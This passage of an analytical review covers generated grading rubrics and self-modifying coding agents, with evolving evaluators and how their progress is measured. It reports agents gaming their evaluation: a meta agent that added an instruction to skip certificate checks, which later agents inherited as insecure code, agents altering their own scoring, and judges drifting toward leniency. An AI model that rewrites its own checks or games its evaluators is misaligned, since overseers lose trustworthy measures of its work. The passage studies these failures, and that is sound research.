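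Removing the checker also lowered the policy's score on LLMEval-Med, another medical benchmark, to 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3. The sets of criteria still had to agree with one another during that run, so agreement alone didn't prevent bad criteria from harming the policy. The checker is only the original model with different instructions. It may work because finding a fault in a criterion is easier than writing a good one, or because training can't change the checker.

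Even valid criteria can add little. Of the 157 in the final audit, 118 covered distinct points that weren't already among the fixed base criteria. This share fell from 89 per cent after the first pass through the training questions to 75 per cent after the fourth, perhaps because there were fewer new criteria left for the model to generate.

Guan and colleagues also had people compare final answers to 50 medical questions without knowing which system had written them. Overall, these raters preferred EvoRubric's answers more often than those of either rival system, mainly because they were more concise and relevant. On completeness, the raters more often preferred the rivals' answers, a tradeoff that an average score would not show.

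Another approach is to test whether generated rubrics rank answers the same way as rubrics written by experts. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade answers to health and research questions by the experts' criteria, and had the small Qwen judge grade the same answers by the generated ones. On HealthBench, the two rankings agreed on 58.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 52.5 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written the rubrics. That is an improvement, but guessing would give about 50 per cent. Some of the disagreement may also come from the small judge, since the test measures the rubric and the judge together.

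### What a reader can learn from the criteria

A generated rubric seems to solve the problem of hidden goals, because anyone can read it. Li and colleagues publish rubrics for the same questions at several stages of training, so readers can check how well this works.

One question is about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48. By the end of training, 80 per cent of the scoring weight is on giving the correct area of 144, a clear criterion that a small judge can check easily. But the generator had to work out the 144 without an answer key. If it had made a mistake, the judge would have rewarded the wrong answer, and the policy might well have made the same mistake because it is the same model as the generator.

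Another user reports a constant sense of dread and asks for help understanding it. The rubrics from early and late in training suggest quite different ideas of a good answer.

| | Step 100 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what dread is | 0.40 | no separate criterion |
| Clear or empathetic language | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Possible causes | 0.10, shared with coping strategies | 0.30 |
| Coping strategies | 0.10, shared with causes | 0.60, together with addressing the feeling |

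Comparing the two rubrics suggests that the goal moved from explanation to advice, although the user had asked to understand the feeling and nobody had decided on the change. Training may have pushed the generator toward coping strategies because the judge can recognise a list of them more easily than a good explanation. With only one rubric from each stage, part of the difference could also be chance.

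The weights can reflect what the judge is able to check as well as what matters to the user. For a request to summarise the effects of AI on software development, the final rubric put 80 per cent of the weight on formatting and the use of certain words, and 20 per cent on the content. Li and colleagues explain that a small judge can check formatting more reliably than content. A reader who assumed the weights showed only what the user wanted would wrongly conclude that content hardly mattered.

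Omissions are even harder to interpret in DynamicRubric, whose criteria depend on the answers the generator is shown. Suppose all eight answers to a question about a medicine warn against taking too much. The generator would get no separation reward for a criterion requiring the warning, so that criterion will tend to disappear, however important the warning is. If the policy later began to leave the warning out of some answers, the criterion would separate them again, but the generator would have to detect the omission to bring it back. EvoRubric also retires criteria that every answer meets, but its base criteria stay fixed. If the warning were among them, an answer that left it out would lose points immediately.

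## Coding agents that evolve together with their evaluators

The systems that train rubrics and policies together change a model's weights, but a coding agent can improve without such changes. It consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it, which gives the model instructions, lets it run commands and edit files, and decides when it has finished. An agent that is good at editing code can therefore edit the program that runs it.

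Researchers have built several systems on this idea and named them after the Gödel machine, but these systems test their rewrites without formally proving that they help. Four of them differ mainly in how much of the system can change.

| System | What it can rewrite | How it picks agents to build on | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's code | The agent's own score and its number of children | The benchmark and the step that writes instructions for changes |
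| Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025) | The agent's code | The scores of the agent and its descendants | The same |
| Hyperagents (March 2026) | The agent's code and the procedure for changing it | The agent's own score and its number of children | The benchmark and the way of picking parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (June 2026) | All of that code and the evaluators | The scores of the agent and its descendants | Sets of labelled cases and the code that does the scoring |

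The language models keep the same weights throughout, so whatever the agents learn ends up in code and instructions that people can read.

### The best agent and the best ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds an archive of coding agents, starting from one. It picks an agent, has it modify a copy of its own code, tests the copy on a coding benchmark and stores the result for later agents to build on. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that one step never changes, in which a handwritten procedure uses the test results and the agent's code to write an instruction for what to improve.

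This design assumes that an agent with a higher benchmark score will also be better at improving agents. That's plausible for a coding benchmark, since improving an agent also involves coding, but it would be a poor assumption if the benchmark tested poetry.

It can fail for coding too. An agent might earn a high score through a tangle of special cases that makes its code hard to improve further. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with all its descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, define an agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, as

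CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade).

Suppose a search has produced three agents and two children of each, and has tested all nine on 10 tasks.

| Agent | Its own passes | Its children's passes | CMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 and 3 | 15/30 = 0.50 |
| B | 5 | 7 and 6 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| C | 6 | 5 and 6 | 17/30 = 0.57 |

A is the best agent in the tree but has the worst descendants. A search guided by the agents' own scores would favour A, while one guided by CMP would favour B. The real search draws a plausible CMP value at random for each agent and builds on the agent with the highest draw, so an agent with few tests might still be chosen.

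Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm also credited a change with what came after it. Both methods judge an agent partly on its ability to make improvements, and chance can distort the results of both. With 30 tests per clade, chance could easily produce the gap between A and B. CMP also reflects only the descendants that the search happened to make. Under certain assumptions, someone who knew every agent's true CMP could implement the Gödel machine without proofs, but a real search has only estimates.

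### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The handwritten step in the Darwin Gödel Machine limits what the machine can discover. A second program could improve that step, but improving the second program would require a third, and so on. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by combining a task agent and a meta agent in one program, called a hyperagent. The task agent performs tasks, and the meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself.

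On the coding benchmark Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine, although nobody had designed them for coding. They did much better than earlier systems at reviewing papers and at designing rewards for robots. They also added tools for self-improvement, such as a persistent memory and a record of past performance. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot reward design were then good at producing agents that grade mathematics. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent.

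Zhang and colleagues say that this doesn't yet establish self-accelerating improvement, because the models, tasks and evaluation stayed fixed. Agents can also learn unsafe behavior from a fixed evaluation. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which some benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. The meta agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited it and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further evolution on a clean benchmark.

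Nobody had asked for insecure code, so this is a fairly clear example of a hidden goal. It came from the benchmark and remained in the agents' instructions after the benchmark was gone. Self-modifying agents have also altered their own scoring, much as EURISKO's rule H59 did when it added its name to other rules' discoveries.

### How the Red Queen system replaces its judges

Tests can score a program automatically, but no such tests exist for research papers. A language model can judge the papers instead, but a fixed judge's scores may stop helping the writer improve once it has learned how to get high ones. The Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its judges during the search. Its name comes from a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors are adapting too.

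Each member of its archive is a workspace, a set of files containing one or more task agents, their evaluators and a meta-agent that can edit them all. The search runs in stretches called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the system freezes one evaluator for each kind of work, such as a single paper reviewer. That reviewer scores every writer until the epoch ends.
2. Meanwhile the search produces new workspaces, and some contain new reviewers. The system tests these on papers with known outcomes, half of them accepted and half rejected.
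3. At the end of the epoch, the reviewer with the best record on those papers takes over. A tie leaves the old one in place.
4. If the reviewer changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers themselves, so the new reviewer can score an old writer's work if the search returns to it.

The "best record" accounts for the amount of evidence. For *S* successes and *F* failures, the system uses the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, a cautious estimate of the true success rate. A reviewer with 5 right out of 5 gets 0.61, and one with 40 right out of 50 gets 0.69, so the second ranks higher despite its lower percentage.

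Replacing a judge can mean rescoring a lot of old work, so the system doubles the gap between checkpoints each time. In a search of 12,288 evaluations with checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 8,192, the judges rescore at most 16,383 old results. Checkpoints every 100 evaluations could require rescoring about 750,000.

A workspace's overall score is the average of its roles' scores. If its coder passes 80 per cent of tasks and its reviewer judges 60 per cent of cases correctly, the workspace scores 0.7. A mediocre coder can therefore survive if it shares a workspace with a good reviewer. A change to code that both use can also help both.

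### Results against a fixed evaluator

The main comparison is with a Huxley-style search over hyperagents that keeps its evaluation fixed. Both searches used GPT-6 Astra for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 for the other work in this table.

| Work | Labelled cases for testing the evaluator | Fixed evaluation | Evolving evaluator | Who did the final scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
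| DeepSWE | Correct and incorrect code changes | 75.0% | 82.1% | Program tests |
| Polyglot | Accepted and rejected code changes | 69.9% | 71.7% | Program tests |
| Writing papers | Accepted and rejected papers | 21.8% accepted | 40.5% accepted | Four automated reviewers |
| Writing proofs | Proofs with human grades | 3.73 out of 7 | 4.33 out of 7 | Three automated graders |

The coding results have the best final evaluation, because tests either pass or fail. But DeepSWE had only 28 held-out tasks, and the new system solved 23 of them to the fixed search's 21. On Polyglot it led by about 119 to 116 out of 166. In the new system's favour, the fixed search did not improve on its best DeepSWE coder even after using several times as much compute as it had needed to find it.

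The reviewers' verdicts probably don't explain the lead on DeepSWE. The system had replaced its code reviewer three times by the time the winning coder appeared, and every reviewer before the last one approved more than 80 per cent of the code changes that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that such a reviewer gives the search almost no signal. Shared code and luck are more likely explanations. Of the accepted code changes, 83 per cent affected parts that the coder and the reviewer both used, or the two roles together.

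No human expert read the papers, and the results depend heavily on the reviewer. One reviewer accepted 5 per cent of the best writer's papers, and another accepted 86 per cent of them. The panel also included a reviewer that had evolved in the new system. Without it, the averages are 25.7 per cent for the fixed search and 43.7 per cent for the evolving one, so the evolving search's lead doesn't depend on that reviewer. Its best writer took about five times as much computing to find as the fixed search's writer, but another writer from the same run reached 38.8 per cent and took nearly the same amount of computing to find as the fixed search's writer.

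The proof results are weaker. The evolved prover scored 4.33, above the 4.07 of a system that people had designed for Olympiad problems. Without the new system's own grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed system scored 4.08. The evolved prover also earned full marks less often, in 48 per cent of gradings compared with 55 per cent for the human-designed system.

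In smaller experiments, the researchers switched off individual parts of the system. When they froze the paper reviewer, it ended up accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its verdicts no longer separated better papers from worse. The frozen reviewer judged 78 per cent of the labelled papers correctly, compared with 95 per cent (give or take about 10 points) for the reviewer in the full system. On proofs, the full system scored 3.60 and a version with a fixed evaluator scored 3.05, but the test had only 20 problems and the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

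The same method can change the tasks instead of the judge. In one experiment, agents wrote reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to walk, and the researchers later tested whether the agents could do the same for jumping. Adding obstacles to the walking task as the search went on raised the average jumping score from 0.306 to 0.365. The agents couldn't raise their scores by writing rewards that were easy to earn, because the reward only trained the robot, and a separate fixed measure scored the result.

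### How far the system judges its own standard

The Red Queen system can change its evaluators, but not the labelled cases it uses to judge them. If it tested each evaluator on every case, a replacement would have to get at least one more case right than its predecessor. With 100 equally weighted cases, there could be at most 100 replacements. They would stop when an evaluator agreed with every label or the search found no better one.

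In practice the system works from estimates. If each estimate is within 3 points of the truth, a new evaluator can be at most 6 points worse than the one it replaces. This guarantee is useful but covers only the labelled cases. The theorem that no program can recognise every improvement does not apply to the gate, because the gate checks a finite list. The gate can still promote an evaluator that does better on the list and worse elsewhere.

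The evolution of the proof grader illustrates what the labels contribute. An early change made the grader much stricter by instructing it to ignore unsupported claims and be wary of large unproved steps. A later change led it to accept terse proofs and proofs that differed from the reference solution, because human graders had accepted them. This later change produced the largest single gain in the winning lineages of the three GPT-5.5 runs. Without the human grades, nothing would have led the search to select the more lenient version.

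This is particularism with a large sample, and it has the usual weakness that bias in the sample carries over to the evaluator. If the conference reviewers who produced the labels undervalued unfashionable work, the best-scoring evaluator would learn to undervalue it too and still score highly. Iacob and colleagues say that a good set of labels keeps evaluators accurate but also limits them to what the labels cover.

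They try to get past those boundaries by adding some of the system's own output to the test. The fixed search's reviewer had accepted 45 per cent of human papers but between 64 and 86 per cent of AI-written ones. In the Red Queen system, once a reviewer has been replaced, the AI-written papers it had accepted become new test cases, and its successors earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

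½ × (accuracy on accepted papers) + ¼ × (accuracy on rejected papers) + ¼ × (share of the AI-written papers rejected).

The resulting reviewer accepted 32 per cent of human papers and about 30 per cent of AI-written ones. Its accuracy on the labelled papers was 80 per cent, against 88 per cent for the fixed search's reviewer. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally stringent on both kinds of paper, but equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two groups are equally good, which nobody checked. People decided that every AI-written test paper should be rejected, so even this part of the standard came from outside the search, and a reviewer would lose credit for accepting an excellent AI-written paper.

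*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended systems that also change their own criteria, with nothing fixed outside them. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys are of the first kind. The Red Queen system falls between the two, but is much closer to the first when its labelled cases are in place. The survey also cites Anthropic's account of its own research, which says that its model Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the company's merged code by May 2026, while choosing which problems matter remained a bottleneck. The figure is self-reported and measures how much code Claude wrote, not how much the research improved.

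### A gain of 8 that is a loss of 1

Replacing a judge makes progress hard to measure. Suppose an old agent scores 70 under the first judge and 79 under the second, while its successor scores 78 under the second. By the second judge's standard, the successor is 1 point worse. Comparing the old agent's original score with the successor's would show a gain of 8, because changing judges added 9 points to the old agent's score.

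The remedy is to keep frozen copies of both agents and both judges, and have each judge score each agent.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 70 | 79 |
| Successor | 69 | 78 |

Comparisons within a column are fair, and here both judges score the successor lower. The misleading gain of 8 came from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right. In practice, developers can often save the agents' answers instead of running the old agents again, as the Red Queen system does. Keeping the same judge is harder, because a company may update the underlying model even if the judge's instructions stay the same.

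Rescoring doesn't always show whether the successor is better. If the first judge had given the successor 73, one judge's scores would show a gain of 3 and the other's a loss of 1, and nothing in the table would show which was right. Even judges that agree may share a mistake, such as scoring long answers too highly.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give a formula for the effect of a shared mistake. Let *b* be the undeserved part of an agent's score from the judge that guided its development, and let λ be the share of this bias that a second judge has too. If the second judge's other errors average out, it overstates the gain by

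λ × (*b* for the successor − *b* for the old agent).

If the first judge gave the successor 6 undeserved points for longer answers, and the second judge is half as biased toward length, the second judge overstates the gain by 3 points. One can't find λ by comparing the two judges, because they might agree because both are right or because they share a bias. Finding λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to length, such as program tests, a panel of experts or a set of answers with reliable grades.

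The Red Queen system has such a reference for its evaluators and coders, so it can compare them across epochs, but it has none for its writers and provers. Erasing old scores keeps the search from mixing two judges' results, but it doesn't show whether this epoch's best writer is better than the previous epoch's. Iacob and colleagues therefore picked the best writer from each epoch and had a fixed panel score them all afterwards, so the panel's make-up matters a great deal.

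### A better agent or a better improver

Rising scores, even from a reliable judge, may show only that the agents have improved, not that they have become better at making improvements. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 26 claimed a better improvement procedure and 23 reported some related comparison. Only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with equal resources.

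The starting point matters because some agents are easier to improve than others. Suppose two agents each solve no tasks, but one has many deep faults and any improver would raise its score by 10 points, while the other has a single typo and any improver would raise its score by 80. If an early improver works on the first agent and a later one works on the second, the later improver looks eight times as good, even though both improvers are equally able.

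A fair test gives both improvers the same agent. One of the four studies did this with two copies of a released system. The original improver added 4.9 points, and the updated one added 7.2.

Another of the four was STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, by Zelikman and colleagues. Its improver is a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code, and it can be run on its own code. The researchers tested the improver from each round on the same new tasks with the same initial solutions. The self-improved version did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a weaker open model. Whether self-improvement worked therefore depended on the language model, which the process did not change.

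The Red Queen experiments compare a search that can replace its evaluators with one that can't, which tests whether replacement is useful. They aren't among the four because they don't run an early and a late meta-agent on the same workspace. The Hyperagents transfer experiment comes closer, but Chen and colleagues exclude it too, because it moved the task agent along with the meta-agent. The separate test of the task agent and the meta-agent partly answers that objection.

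Even an ordinary claim of a better agent needs care, because a search that keeps the best of many noisy scores will seem to make progress. Suppose a system tests its first agent and 99 modified versions, none of which is really any better. The second agent tested has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the third 1 in 3, and so on, so on average the system accepts

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

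useless changes. The best of 100 such scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the first on average. On a benchmark of 60 tasks where every agent has an even chance at each task, that is about 16 percentage points of imaginary improvement. Real searches reuse the same tasks, which makes the errors less independent and usually the effect smaller, but it doesn't go away.

Testing an agent on new tasks shows how much of its gain is real. In one study in the survey, the Mendel Gödel Machine raised its score on the 60 tasks used for evolution from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent, but gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other coding benchmarks. A comparison agent evolved with the Huxley method lost 3.4 points on one of them. Judging an agent by its descendants doesn't help if they are all learning the quirks of the same 60 tasks.

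In 14 of the 90 studies, the system could change its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of those 14 reported no fixed outside reference to check the changes against, so readers can't tell whether higher scores came from a better agent or a more lenient evaluator.

Chen and colleagues ran into a version of the problem themselves when they had an AI assistant do the first round of classifying the studies. A person then independently classified a random sample of 30. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing who had made which classification, and sided with the person 174 times. The assistant's errors tended to make the field look better than it was. Across all 90 studies, where most of the classifications still come from the assistant, 60 per cent appear to have tested their systems on tasks not used in development. Among the 22 of those studies in the human-checked sample,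 the figure was 45 per cent.
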